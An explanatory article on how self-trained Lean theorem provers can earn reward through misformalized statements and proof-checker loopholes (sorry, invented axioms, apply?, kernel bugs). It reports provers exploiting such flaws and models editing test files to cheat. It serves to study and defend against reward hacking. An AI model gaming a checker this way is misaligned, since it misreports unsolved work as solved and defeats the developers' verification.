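# Misformalized statements and proof-checker loopholes in self-trained theorem provers

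## How a theorem prover learns from its own checked proofs

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a proof written in a precise formal language. AI researchers mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. By the Lean project's own count in June 2026, more than 750 people had contributed over 270,000 formalized theorems. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, lets new proofs build on old ones. In this field, a prover is a language model trained to write proofs in a formal language.

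Theorem provers have a source of training data that most language models lack, because the proof checker Lean can tell right proofs from wrong ones without a human reader. Developers can have a prover write thousands of attempts, discard those Lean rejects, and train the next version on the rest. Elsewhere in AI, training on a score tends to produce models that raise the score in ways the designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Whether Lean is as hard to exploit as it appears depends on what it checks and on how the surrounding training program uses the result.

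### One exercise through the loop

With Mathlib loaded, three lines of Lean are enough to state and prove the school exercise "Let x be a real number greater than 3. Show that its square is greater than 9."

```lean
theorem sq_gt_nine (x : ℝ) (h : x > 3) :
    x ^ 2 > 9 := by
  nlinarith [h]
```

The word `theorem` introduces a result and `sq_gt_nine` names it. `(x : ℝ)` declares x to be a real number, and `(h : x > 3)` is the hypothesis, labeled `h` so that the proof can refer to it. The conclusion follows the colon. The formal statement ends at `:=`, and the proof after it is a single tactic, a command that builds part of a proof automatically. `nlinarith` handles inequalities by contradiction. Here it assumes that x² is at most 9, then multiplies known facts together. Since x − 3 is positive, so is (x − 3)², which gives x² > 6x − 9. Because x > 3, the right-hand side exceeds 9, which contradicts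 the assumption.

The loop needs a large stock of such statements. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, wrote 327 of them by hand from textbooks and competition problems, and suggested that "informal to formal machine translation" might one day supply them. Researchers now call that translation autoformalization and routinely use it to produce training problems. For instance, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used it to widen the range of problems for the Chinese company DeepSeek's prover.

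For the exercise above, the translating model reads the English and writes everything up to `:= by`, followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles this stub with a warning and no error. At this stage, a successful compile shows only that the statement is well-formed Lean, and no step in the process compares the statement with the English.

The prover then receives the stub and writes, say, 32 candidate proofs. Most candidates for hard problems fail for routine reasons. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) reports the errors that one prover made on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formalized competition problems. On the test half, 22.6 percent of the error messages came from a simpler relative of `nlinarith` failing to find a contradiction, and another 16.3 percent came from names that do not exist in the library. Each candidate goes through an acceptance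 check, meaning everything the training program runs to decide whether a proof counts. The program stores each accepted proof with its statement, and developers fine-tune the model on these pairs. The new model then tries the same pool of statements and solves a few that its predecessor could not.

### From the source file to the kernel

Lean processes each candidate in stages, which its official manual, The Lean Language Reference, describes under *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser turns the file's text into a syntax tree, and Lean expands shorthand notation into more basic syntax. The elaborator then translates the result into a much smaller core language and fills in what the writer left implicit, such as the fact that 3 and 9 are real numbers here. Tactics run during this stage. If `nlinarith` finds its contradiction, it produces a proof term, a complete derivation in the core language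 that is usually far longer than the line that produced it.

After a tactic produces a proof, Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that checks finished proofs, verifies it. In Lean's logic a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel checks that the object has the right type. It does not search or guess. A bug in `nlinarith` does little harm because the kernel independently checks any term the tactic produces. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a proof-writing program can be arbitrarily complicated without adding to what users must trust beyond the kernel.

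The guide limits this guarantee to proofs that someone exports from Lean and checks separately, a condition that matters for training. Anyone who relies on a proof that stays inside the running Lean process also trusts the parser and the elaborator.

When the kernel accepts a theorem, Lean adds it to its environment, the record of everything it has defined and proved, and later saves that record to disk. The training program normally reads a log of errors, warnings and information messages instead. This matters when a proof contains `sorry`, which the elaborator turns into an appeal to `sorryAx`, an axiom (a proposition that Lean accepts without proof). Lean's documentation states that `sorryAx` "can be used to prove anything". The kernel accepts the resulting term because it is valid given the axiom, and the log reports the `sorry` only as a warning. A program that checks only for errors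 would count the file as a proof.

A file can also declare its own axioms. If it declares `axiom shortcut : 0 = 1`, any theorem below that line can be proved, whatever it states. Lean tracks which axioms each theorem depends on, as The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. A list that includes `sorryAx` or a custom axiom exposes the loophole, but only if someone runs the command.

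During training, reloading Mathlib for every candidate proof would waste a lot of time, so developers keep Lean running behind a read-eval-print loop (REPL), a program that takes in a piece of code, runs it, returns Lean's messages and waits for the next piece. Polu and colleagues wrote one called lean-gym. The experiments in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) used the Kimina Lean Server, which keeps a pool of these processes running to check many proofs at once. The training program still has to turn Lean's messages into a yes or no for each proof.

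A prover's developers can choose how strictly to check its proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* ranks four checks by strength and places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code written to deceive the user.

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling with no errors or warnings | Unfinished proofs, `sorry` in the theorem itself, honest bugs in tactics | `sorry` in an imported file, invented axioms |
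| `#print axioms` | Any reliance on `sorry` or a non-standard axiom | Code that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
| lean4checker, which replays the saved file through the kernel | Theorems that entered the environment unchecked | Code that alters how Lean interprets the statement, or a corrupted saved file |
| comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox and compares it with a trusted copy of the statement | An altered statement, malicious code in the build | Kernel bugs, a broken sandbox, a mistake in the trusted statement |

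Developers trade strictness for speed when checking proofs. The mathematical AI company Axiom offers a checking service, *verify proof*, that compares a candidate with the original statement and rejects `sorry` and unapproved axioms. Axiom concedes that a creative enough adversary could make an invalid proof pass, and it points users with untrusted code to slower, isolated checkers. In the Meta proving system described in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), the model tries out proof fragments in a REPL as it works, and a separate program, SafeVerify, tests the final file against the original statement. That system solves problems with existing models. A training run has to check vastly more files, so developers have more reason to use the quick check.

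### Expert iteration

The loop of sampling proofs, keeping the accepted ones and training on them is called expert iteration. Polu and colleagues trace it to work on the board game Go, where a program improved by learning from its own play. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) brought the approach to language models that write proofs. They reasoned that success can be determined automatically in both Go and theorem proving.

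GPT-f worked in Metamath, an older and more austere formal language. In each round it tried to prove the theorems in its training set, and the researchers added the proofs it found to the human ones and retrained it. They also trained it to predict which intermediate goals it would prove, so the search could focus on those. After two rounds the larger model's success rate on unseen theorems rose from 42.56 to 47.21 percent. Adding the new proofs without the goal predictions raised it only to 43.15 percent, so at this early stage the prover gained little from imitating its own proofs. With more search, the final system proved 56.22 percent of held-out theorems, against 21.16 percent for the best earlier system.

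The 2022 work moved the method to Lean, and later provers use variations of its procedure. In round k, the researchers ran the current model θₖ on a fixed set of statements and kept the successful searches Sₖ. They combined Sₖ with the successes of all earlier rounds and the human proofs to form a dataset Dₖ, then fine-tuned the base model θ₀ on Dₖ to get θₖ₊₁. A proof that passes the check in one round therefore stays in the training data for every later round. Over the run, the share of about 25,000 Mathlib training theorems that the model could prove rose from 67.8 to 76.0 percent, and by iteration 9 the model had generated more than 90 percent of its training data.

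In a test on 5,600 machine-made inequalities, the retrained models solved six problems on the hardest tier without being given any proofs at that level, while repeated sampling from an unchanged model solved none. The method is attractive because models can learn to solve harder problems without being given proofs of them. But the check has to be sound, because by the later rounds very little of the training data comes from outside the loop.

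Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lean-STaR*, applied expert iteration to a model that writes an informal thought in English before each tactic. Two rounds raised its score on miniF2F from 32.8 to 34.8 percent. One sample output has an arithmetic mistake in the English, but the Lean proof is correct because a tactic did the arithmetic. The filter keeps or discards each attempt based only on the Lean proof, so mistaken reasoning can enter the training data alongside a valid proof.

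In 2025 Ren and colleagues described expert iteration as "a widely adopted framework" for building provers, and it remained in use in 2026. Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained two existing provers to repair their own failed proofs, turning every successful chain of repairs into new training examples. *OptProver* (2026) describes a prover for optimization problems for which most of the gain came in the first round, and each further round added less. *LeanPolish* (2026) lists two systems that use expert iteration to teach models to shorten existing proofs.

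Reinforcement learning uses the same check, but it updates the model's weights after every batch and learns from failures too. Expert iteration discards failures and trains the model to imitate the remaining proofs, usually in a few large rounds. Ren and colleagues gave each proof a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise, and in each step sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. Their algorithm compares each proof's reward with the average for that theorem. If 4 of the 32 proofs pass, the average is 0.125, so an accepted proof is 0.875 above average and a rejected one is 0.125 below. The update then makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely and proofs like the rejected ones less likely. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) also gave a negative reward to proofs with serious errors. In all these schemes, the pass-or-fail result doesn't show how a finished proof passed.

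### The claim in two versions

People who say that a formal verifier cannot be gamed may mean that if a model's training reward comes from a formal check, the model can earn it only by solving the problem. Or they may mean only the weaker claim that the kernel accepts only valid proofs of the statement it is given.

Researchers seldom assert the strong version outright, but it tends to appear in how they describe their data. In April 2026, Li and colleagues called their pipeline for producing training examples "hallucination-free" because the Lean compiler had validated every corrected solution. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (June 23, 2026), an article for a general audience on Lean's influence in mathematics, said that Lean's verification lets researchers "create and trust" AI-generated work. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026)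 report a common intuition that Lean benchmarks are "self-verifying" because the kernel checks every proof.

When the kernel accepts a proof, it gives certainty only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki told a course in Hanoi that a proof assistant offers an absolute guarantee "relative to a tiny kernel", and that a green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem (Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*). According to lecture notes from a spring 2026 course at MIT, humans must make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant. Even the kernel's narrow guarantee depends on the kernel being correct. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a soundness bug that Lean's developers had to repair in the official kernel in mid-2026, and independent kernels now serve as a cross-check.

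In his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's creator, de Moura, warns that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut" and gives this as the reason the kernel must be sound. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one party to a public bet about Lean's soundness writes that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that it is "pretentious and silly" to pretend that Lean will be spared.

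The weak version can be true while the strong version is false, because the strong version depends on two more assumptions, each of which can fail in its own way. The first is that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. The second is that the acceptance check passes a file only when the kernel has accepted a proof of exactly that statement from the standard axioms.

### Wrong statements and loophole proofs

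A misformalized statement is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original problem. Small slips can cause this. For example, suppose the exercise is to prove that x² > 9 for every real number x > 3. Replacing `ℝ` with `ℕ`, the natural numbers, limits the theorem to 4, 5, 6 and so on, leaving out numbers like 3.5 and π. Adding a stray hypothesis `x < 3` makes the statement vacuous: its hypotheses contradict each other, so any conclusion follows, and one short tactic proves that x² exceeds 9 or a million. In both cases the kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the prover earns a reward for proving the wrong statement.

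In 2022, Polu and colleagues reported successes that included two statements adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They acknowledged in a footnote that one of the two was much weaker than the original problem.

Slips can also make a problem impossible. Without `h`, the exercise is to prove that every real number has a square above 9, which is false for zero. Moalla and colleagues ran their system on a collection of formalized research conjectures in which the entry for the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis, and the system produced a short disproof of the statement as written. In training, an impossible statement yields no reward to a prover that can only submit valid proofs. If the check accepts a "proof" of such a statement, the check is faulty.

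A loophole proof is a file that passes the acceptance check without proving the given formal statement. It might contain a `sorry`, which a training program that looks only for errors would miss, or add its own axiom. It might keep the name `sq_gt_nine` but change the conclusion to x² > 0, which a program that searches the log for the theorem's name would miss. The rarest and most serious kind exploits a bug in Lean itself.

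Misformalized statements and checker loopholes need different remedies. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that reviewing a dataset will not repair a bypass of the kernel, and restricting tactics will not restore a missing hypothesis. Rerunning old files through a stricter checker exposes many loophole proofs with little effort. But the checker will still pass a proof of a misformalized statement, because the proof is valid, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem to find the error.

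## Why a small gap in the check can grow over training rounds

If a prover writes a loophole proof once in every 2,000 attempts, such proofs are a negligible share of its output. But expert iteration trains only on files that pass the check, and for a hard statement almost nothing else passes, so loophole proofs can make up a large share of the training data for that statement. A simple selection model shows how far they can spread through the training data as a whole and what the spread depends on.

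### Loophole proofs among the accepted ones

For a given statement, let each attempt be an honest proof with probability g and a loophole proof with probability e. The check accepts both and rejects everything else. The share of loophole proofs among the accepted attempts is then

e / (g + e)

Suppose e is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If the prover finds an honest proof in half its attempts, loophole proofs make up 0.0005 / 0.5005, or about 0.1 percent, of accepted attempts. If honest proofs are as rare as loophole proofs, the share is one half. If the prover can't find an honest proof of the statement, g is zero and every accepted attempt is a loophole proof, however small e is.

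Developers sample each statement many times, which gives rare events more chances. One attempt avoids the loophole with probability 1 − e, and k independent attempts all avoid it with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. The chance of at least one loophole proof is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

With e = 0.0005 and 64 attempts, that comes to about 3.15 percent.

### Two rounds of an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A pool holds 100,000 formal statements. The prover easily proves 40,000 and cannot prove the other 60,000, either because they are too hard or because a bad translation made them false. It makes 64 attempts at each statement with e = 0.0005, and the developers keep one accepted proof per statement.

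In round one, the 40,000 easy statements get honest proofs. (This example excludes the few dozen loophole proofs that would also be kept for these statements if the developers chose among accepted proofs at random.) Of the other 60,000 statements, 3.15 percent, or about 1,890, get a loophole proof. The kept set therefore has about 41,890 proofs, 4.5 percent of them loophole proofs.

The developers train on this set, which we assume raises e tenfold, to 0.005. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since a model that exactly copied the mix in its training data would write loophole proofs 4.5 percent of the time. In round two the prover tries only the 58,110 statements that still lack an accepted proof, and it now solves 2 percent of them honestly. For each of the rest, 64 attempts at the higher rate produce at least one loophole proof 27 percent of the time.

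| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Statements tried | 100,000 | 58,110 |
| Loophole rate per attempt (e) | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| New honest proofs | 40,000 | about 1,160 |
| New loophole proofs | about 1,890 | about 15,630 |
| Loophole share of the new proofs | 4.5% | 93% |
| Loophole share of all proofs kept so far | 4.5% | 30% |

The loophole share jumps both because e rises and because the prover retries only the unsolved statements. In the model, if e had stayed at 0.0005, retrying only the unsolved statements would still have raised the loophole share of the new proofs to 61 percent. If e had risen but the prover had retried the whole pool, the share in that round would have been 28 percent. Retrying only the failures removes the 40,000 statements whose honest proofs diluted the loophole proofs in round one, and leaves the statements where g is low. It also makes the errors permanent,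 because a statement with a loophole proof counts as solved and a later, better prover never retries it.

Developers work this way because proving easy theorems again wastes computing time. In each round of expert iteration for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues sampled proofs only for challenging problems left unsolved by earlier rounds, then added the accepted proofs to the training set. In *REAL-Prover* (2025), each improved model attempts statements that its predecessor could not solve. By contrast, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, sampled 16 proofs for each statement in a pool that reached 1.78 million, and kept one accepted proof per statement at random. Checking the proofs from one pass took 10 hours on 8,000 processors.

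Reinforcement learning can similarly concentrate the flaw through the choice of problems. Ren and colleagues restricted reinforcement learning to problems "sufficiently challenging yet solvable" by the fine-tuned model. If developers judge solvability with the same flawed check, a false statement with one accepted loophole proof looks like a hard but solvable problem. In the invented example, at the lower rate, a group of 32 attempts at such a statement contains a loophole proof only 1.6 percent of the time. When it does, that proof earns the only reward in the group.

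Selection also favors misformalized statements, even with a perfect checker. When a translation error makes a hard problem trivial, the problem moves from the unsolved set to the solved set. Lin and colleagues first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, then learned that one was misformalized.

### False statements as a test of the checker

For a false statement g is zero for certain, so any file that passes must have used a loophole. (This assumes, as mathematicians do, that Lean's standard axioms are consistent.)

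Vacuous statements can look false, yet Lean rightly accepts proofs of them. To be sure that a statement is false, someone has to find a counterexample, a case that satisfies every hypothesis but not the conclusion. Any accepted proof of that statement then shows that the check is flawed, even if nobody understands the proof.

GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, proposed using this in training. The pseudonymous poster, who also wrote the checking program SafeVerify, suggested mixing in known-false statements as "canaries", or including both a statement and its negation and watching for a prover that "proves" both. (Some training loops already attempt negations, though mainly to weed out bad statements.)

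At e = 0.0005, 64 attempts at a single canary, a statement known to be false, have only a 3 percent chance of exposing the loophole. With 100 canaries there are 6,400 attempts, and the chance rises to 96 percent if the prover tries the loophole on canaries as often as on anything else. But the AI researcher Jason Rute replied that a language model may not bother to prove something blatantly false, and might only attempt less obvious cases. If the rate on canaries were ten times lower, the same 100 would expose the loophole 27 percent of the time. The canaries should therefore resemble the rest of the pool, which makes them harder to write and to certify as false.

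GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may end up selecting models that avoid canaries and still use the loophole elsewhere.

### Where the model is too simple

The example assumed that the loophole turns up. If no attempt ever contains it, the filter has nothing to select. The check for DeepSeek's V2 prover, by Ren and colleagues, let through a proof-search command called `apply?` even when it had found no proof. The earlier prover, V1.5, used the same Lean version, but Huajian Xin, who worked on it, wrote in the Lean chat thread on V2 that he had not observed the command in any V1.5 proof. The gap apparently had no effect until V2. Another participant, Thomas Zhu, wrote that a model needs to write the command only "once" to find the exploit.

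*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a setting without Lean, that a small share of cheating examples early in training can lead to widespread cheating later, depending on the model. The models had to combine given numbers into a target number by arithmetic, but could also edit the test file that graded them. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, six never learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests. About 1.2 percent were cheats, which o4-mini had produced when it could not find a real solution, as the selection model predicts. After this fine-tuning, most of the larger models began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems. Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat, and the smaller models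 cheated less than 20 percent of the time or not at all.

In the example, e also rises on statements that the prover has never solved, which requires a loophole learned on one problem to carry over to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies when this happens. It starts from an idealized form of reinforcement learning that penalizes the model for straying from its starting point. Under this form, training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a problem by the same factor, so the ratio of e to g on each problem never changes. The overall share of false answers can still drift, because training changes how much each problem contributes to the total. In the paper's setup, it drifted by about 6 percentage points.

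Real training updates one set of weights for all problems, which breaks the balance. The researchers trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. Training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer raises that answer's probability, and training on one that rejects it lowers the probability. At the start, 12.8 percent of accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5 percent when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the share averaged 16 percent, but ranged from 2 to 56 percent across ten runs. With a learning rate three times higher, the wrong answer that worked on every problem gained an average of 60 percentage points and grew in all ten runs. When every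 problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

By this account, a `sorry` that the training program overlooks should grow more common because it works on any statement, while a trick that relies on a quirk of one statement should fade. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis for large language models. Expert iteration differs in that it discards rejected attempts, which could make the problem worse because nothing directly discourages a loophole on the problems where it fails.

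Only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek first released for its prover used the faulty command. Rute was surprised that it was not more common, since "You could solve everything with it." Another participant guessed that training had not gone on long enough to narrow the model's output to that trick. The command may also have been rare because it passed the check only in combination with another unusual feature of the proof, so it did not work universally. For LongCat-Flash-Prover, another prover trained with reinforcement learning, the developers did measure a jump in cheating.

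The share of loophole proofs also depends on which accepted proofs the developers keep. Suppose the prover in the example proves each easy statement in half its attempts and the developers keep every accepted proof. Round one then yields 1.28 million honest proofs and 3,200 loophole proofs, a share of 0.25 percent. Keeping only one proof per statement raises the share to 4.5 percent, because the many honest proofs of an easy theorem are reduced to one, while a single loophole proof of a hard theorem stays. Developers have sound reasons to deduplicate, as Polu and colleagues did when they in effect merged all the successful searches for a statement into one proof tree.

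A preference for short proofs raises the share of loophole proofs further. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten Lean proofs. In each round, they sampled four rewrites of each proof and started the next round from the shortest one that Lean accepted. The method cut one proof of a competition problem from 1,097 tokens to 76. Training their base model on shortened proofs also improved its miniF2F score by 2 percent, so prover developers have a reason to copy the method. But a loophole proof can be a single line. If training always keeps the shortest accepted proof and the loophole proof is always the shortest, then in round one of the example even 1,260 easy statements would end up with a loophole proof, and the overall share would be 7.5 percent.

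### Does enough exploration find every flaw?

In proposing canaries, GasStationManager argued that when the proof checker's verdict is the reward, any flaw that helps a proof pass also raises the reward, and "with sufficient exploration the models will find it." Fixing each flaw after someone notices it leads to a constant arms race, so GasStationManager advised developers to expect bugs and design the training to cope with them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward," and they recommended building the strictest available checks into the reward.

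The amount of exploration needed depends on e. One pass over the Goedel-Prover pool at 16 attempts per statement is about 28 million attempts. A trick that the prover would write once in ten million attempts has a 94 percent chance of appearing in that pass, while one it would write once in ten billion has a 0.3 percent chance. The argument is therefore strong for short exploits made of ordinary commands. It is much weaker for a kernel bug that takes pages of unusual code, because a half-finished exploit earns no reward to guide the prover toward the rest.

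These probabilities are easy to misjudge, though. In the DeepSeek thread, someone suggested that a model might run operating-system commands from inside Lean to make the test program report success. Zhu thought this very unlikely because it would not appear in the training data. Alex Meiburg replied that the underlying language model had certainly seen Lean code that interacts with the operating system, and Zhu accepted the criticism.

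Rute doubted that there would always be bugs to find. He argued that a properly done check depends on a small amount of heavily inspected code. Independent checkers, translation into other logical systems and a formally verified kernel could back it up. Once the community had standard tools, he argued, only a "really ingenious exploit", such as a true kernel bug, would remain. He proposed a fast checker for training loops, with slower and more rigorous checks run periodically and on all final results. Under the selection model, however, the fast checker determines what the next model learns from, so the slower checks should also be used to remove bad proofs from the stored data before each round of training.

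GasStationManager agreed that the tools were necessary but thought they might be enough only "for now". Some users need to trust more than the kernel, for example when they want guarantees about compiled programs. And training loops at the time gave models an incentive to break the checker without telling anyone. Rute called these fair worries.

Lean's release notes have since described a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any theorem accepted, even under comparator. The notes credit a named person, not a training run, with finding it.

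*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a public $256 bet on whether an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds the flaw. Both parties expect more such bugs, and expect AI systems to exploit them. The party betting against this outcome argues that exploits are brittle, and that experienced Lean programmers can inspect a suspicious proof from many angles until something looks wrong. Such inspection works for a famous theorem that people want to read, but no one reads the proofs in a training loop that accepts thousands an hour.

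## How often formal statements fail to say what was meant

Few people read the statements in a training pool. A misformalized statement can be false, vacuous, weaker than the original problem, or different but still hard. The harm it does depends on how the mistake changes the prover's chance of success.

### Four effects on a prover

A false statement has a counterexample. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, describe a tool for reviewing Lean statements, and one of their examples is the theorem that n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m at most n. Without that hypothesis it reads:

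```lean
theorem sub_add_bad (n m : ℕ) :
    n - m + m = n := by sorry
```

Lean's subtraction on ℕ stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. This makes the statement n − m + m = n false without the hypothesis m ≤ n. With n = 0 and m = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. A translator thinking of ordinary subtraction could easily leave the hypothesis out, since it isn't needed over the integers. If the acceptance check is sound, a prover just wastes attempts on the false statement.

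Vacuous statements are easy to prove, and the contradiction in their hypotheses can be hard to see. An early release of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, included a problem about an infinite word W whose shortest repeating period is N. Its hypotheses were:

```lean
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last line is meant to rule out any period smaller than N. But zero is smaller than N, and every word has period zero because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show that a model can derive a contradiction from `hW'` in a few lines and then prove any conclusion. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the problem.

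A weaker statement leaves out part of the work. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then for the cases in which the two sides of the inequality are equal. Common versions of miniF2F ask only for the inequality. With the variables renamed, the statement is:

```lean
theorem triangle_sides (x y z : ℝ)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z)
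    (hxy : z < x + y) (hxz : y < x + z) (hyz : x < y + z) :
    x^2*y*(x - y) + y^2*z*(y - z) + z^2*x*(z - x) ≥ 0 := by sorry
```

The prover gets full credit without finding the equality case. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how Aristotle, a prover from the AI company Harmonic, resolved one of Paul Erdős's open problems by proving a formal version weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the error until Aristotle's trivial proof appeared.

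Finally, a statement can change its meaning and stay hard, or become harder. This is a competition problem in miniF2F:

```lean
theorem amc12b_2021_p3 (x : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 2 + 1 / (1 + 1 / (2 + 2 / (3 + x))) = 144 / 53) :
    x = 3 / 4 := by sorry
```

In ordinary mathematics, the equation makes sense only where no denominator is zero. Lean defines division by zero to return zero, so the left side also has a value at x = −3, x = −4 and x = −11/3, and a complete proof has to rule those points out. The left side equals 8/3, 3 and 2 there, none of which is 144/53, so the theorem is still true. Deming Xu, a participant in a Lean forum thread, could not get a DeepSeek model to prove it and eventually found a proof by splitting into cases. A successful proof is still real mathematics, but it solves a slightly different problem from the one the competition set.

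### ProverBench and mathd_algebra_275

DeepSeek released ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, alongside its V2 prover in April 2025. Fifteen come from a recent American competition and the rest from textbooks and tutorials. In *ProverBench*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) asked what quality control the benchmark had received, and within two hours he found a problem whose English statement was itself false. The problem states that if a polynomial of degree n equals the remainder of i modulo 2 at each i from 0 to n, then its value at n + 1 is 1 for even n and 0 for odd n. For n = 1 the polynomial is x, and its value at 2 is 2, not 0.

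Other readers found worse. Alex Meiburg posted a problem about a linear function f with f(1, 0) = 3 and f(0, 1) = −5. With the names changed, the Lean version is:

```lean
variable (f : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

axiom f10 : f (1, 0) = 3
axiom f01 : f (0, 1) = -5

lemma f_formula (a b : ℤ) : f (a, b) = 3 * a - 5 * b := sorry
```

The first line makes f an arbitrary additive function, so each axiom applies to every such function. For the zero function, `f10` becomes 0 = 3. Eric Wieser posted a one-line proof of a contradiction from these axioms, so any theorem placed below them has a proof. `#print axioms` would list `f10` for such a proof, but the axiom belongs to the problem file, so a check that only looks for changes to that file would not flag it.

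Meiburg estimated that about a third of the dataset used axioms. Not all of them are contradictory. Thomas Zhu noticed that when a textbook problem had parts (a) and (b), the formal version of (b) sometimes assumed (a) as an axiom, which is harmless if (a) is true. (Sabbir Rahman pointed out that an ordinary hypothesis would have done the same job.)

Niels Voss looked at three consecutive number theory problems and found a fault in each. In one, the theorem should state that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ. The formal version names the sum `z` inside one hypothesis, then uses `z` again in the conclusion, where it is undefined. Lean did not report an error because its autoImplicit feature, which declares missing variables automatically, treated `z` as an arbitrary number. The theorem therefore means that 4kxy − 1 divides no number, which is false because it divides itself. Zhu urged everyone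 to turn the feature off when a language model writes the statements.

Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some ProverBench problems through contradictory axioms. Nobody in the thread produced such a proof. But Zhu had found something similar in miniF2F, in a problem that gives the value of one power of the fourth root of 11 and asks for another:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
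    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by sorry
```

If y is the fourth root of 11 and y^(3x − 3) = 1/5, then y^(6x + 2) = (1/5)² · y⁸ = 121/25, because 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8. The Lean statement doesn't mark the exponent 1/4 as a real number, so Lean treats 1 and 4 as natural numbers and rounds the quotient down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis `h` becomes 1 = 1/5. This is false, so the statement is vacuous, and the single tactic `norm_num at h`, which simplifies the numbers in `h`, proves it.

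DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved this statement by using `exfalso`, a command that replaces the goal with a contradiction to be derived from the hypotheses. Kimina-Prover, a competing model, did not solve it. Zhu thought the DeepSeek model "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning. That is possible, but one proof is weak evidence for it. Simplifying the hypotheses is a common first step, and here it reveals the contradiction even if training never rewarded the prover for looking for one. Both teams had missed the error. Harmonic's cleaned-up miniF2F already had the correct version, and the Kimina team merged Zhu's fix into its own copy the same day.

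### Hand audits of miniF2F and ProofNet

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their formal statements and corrected more than 300 of them. Sixteen of the formal statements had been impossible to prove. One concerns a number r and its cube root. For negative r, Mathlib's power function returns half the cube root of −r instead of the ordinary cube root, so some negative r satisfies the hypothesis but violates the conclusion. Requiring r to be nonnegative fixes the statement.

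Most of the other corrections removed simplifications. The researchers labeled these statements "simplified" or, if the formal goal differed significantly from the original, "excessively simplified". They then tested provers on the old and new statements, with 32 attempts per problem. On the test half of the benchmark, the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model solved fewer of the new statements overall, but it did better on the problems that had been impossible to prove.

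| Test problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All 244 | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| 13 formerly unprovable | 0 | 5 |
| 40 simplified | 36 | 29 |
| 45 excessively simplified | 37 | 27 |

An older DeepSeek model, V1.5, fell much further on the excessively simplified problems in the validation half, from 26 of 36 to 7.

A similar review of ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate textbook problems, found mistakes in 118 of them, about 32 percent. Auguste Poiroux and colleagues describe the review in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024). In each of three rounds, they read every statement, searched automatically for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and ran a prover on the benchmark. They then read the prover's proofs to see whether any exploited a flaw they had missed. They released the corrected set as ProofNet#.

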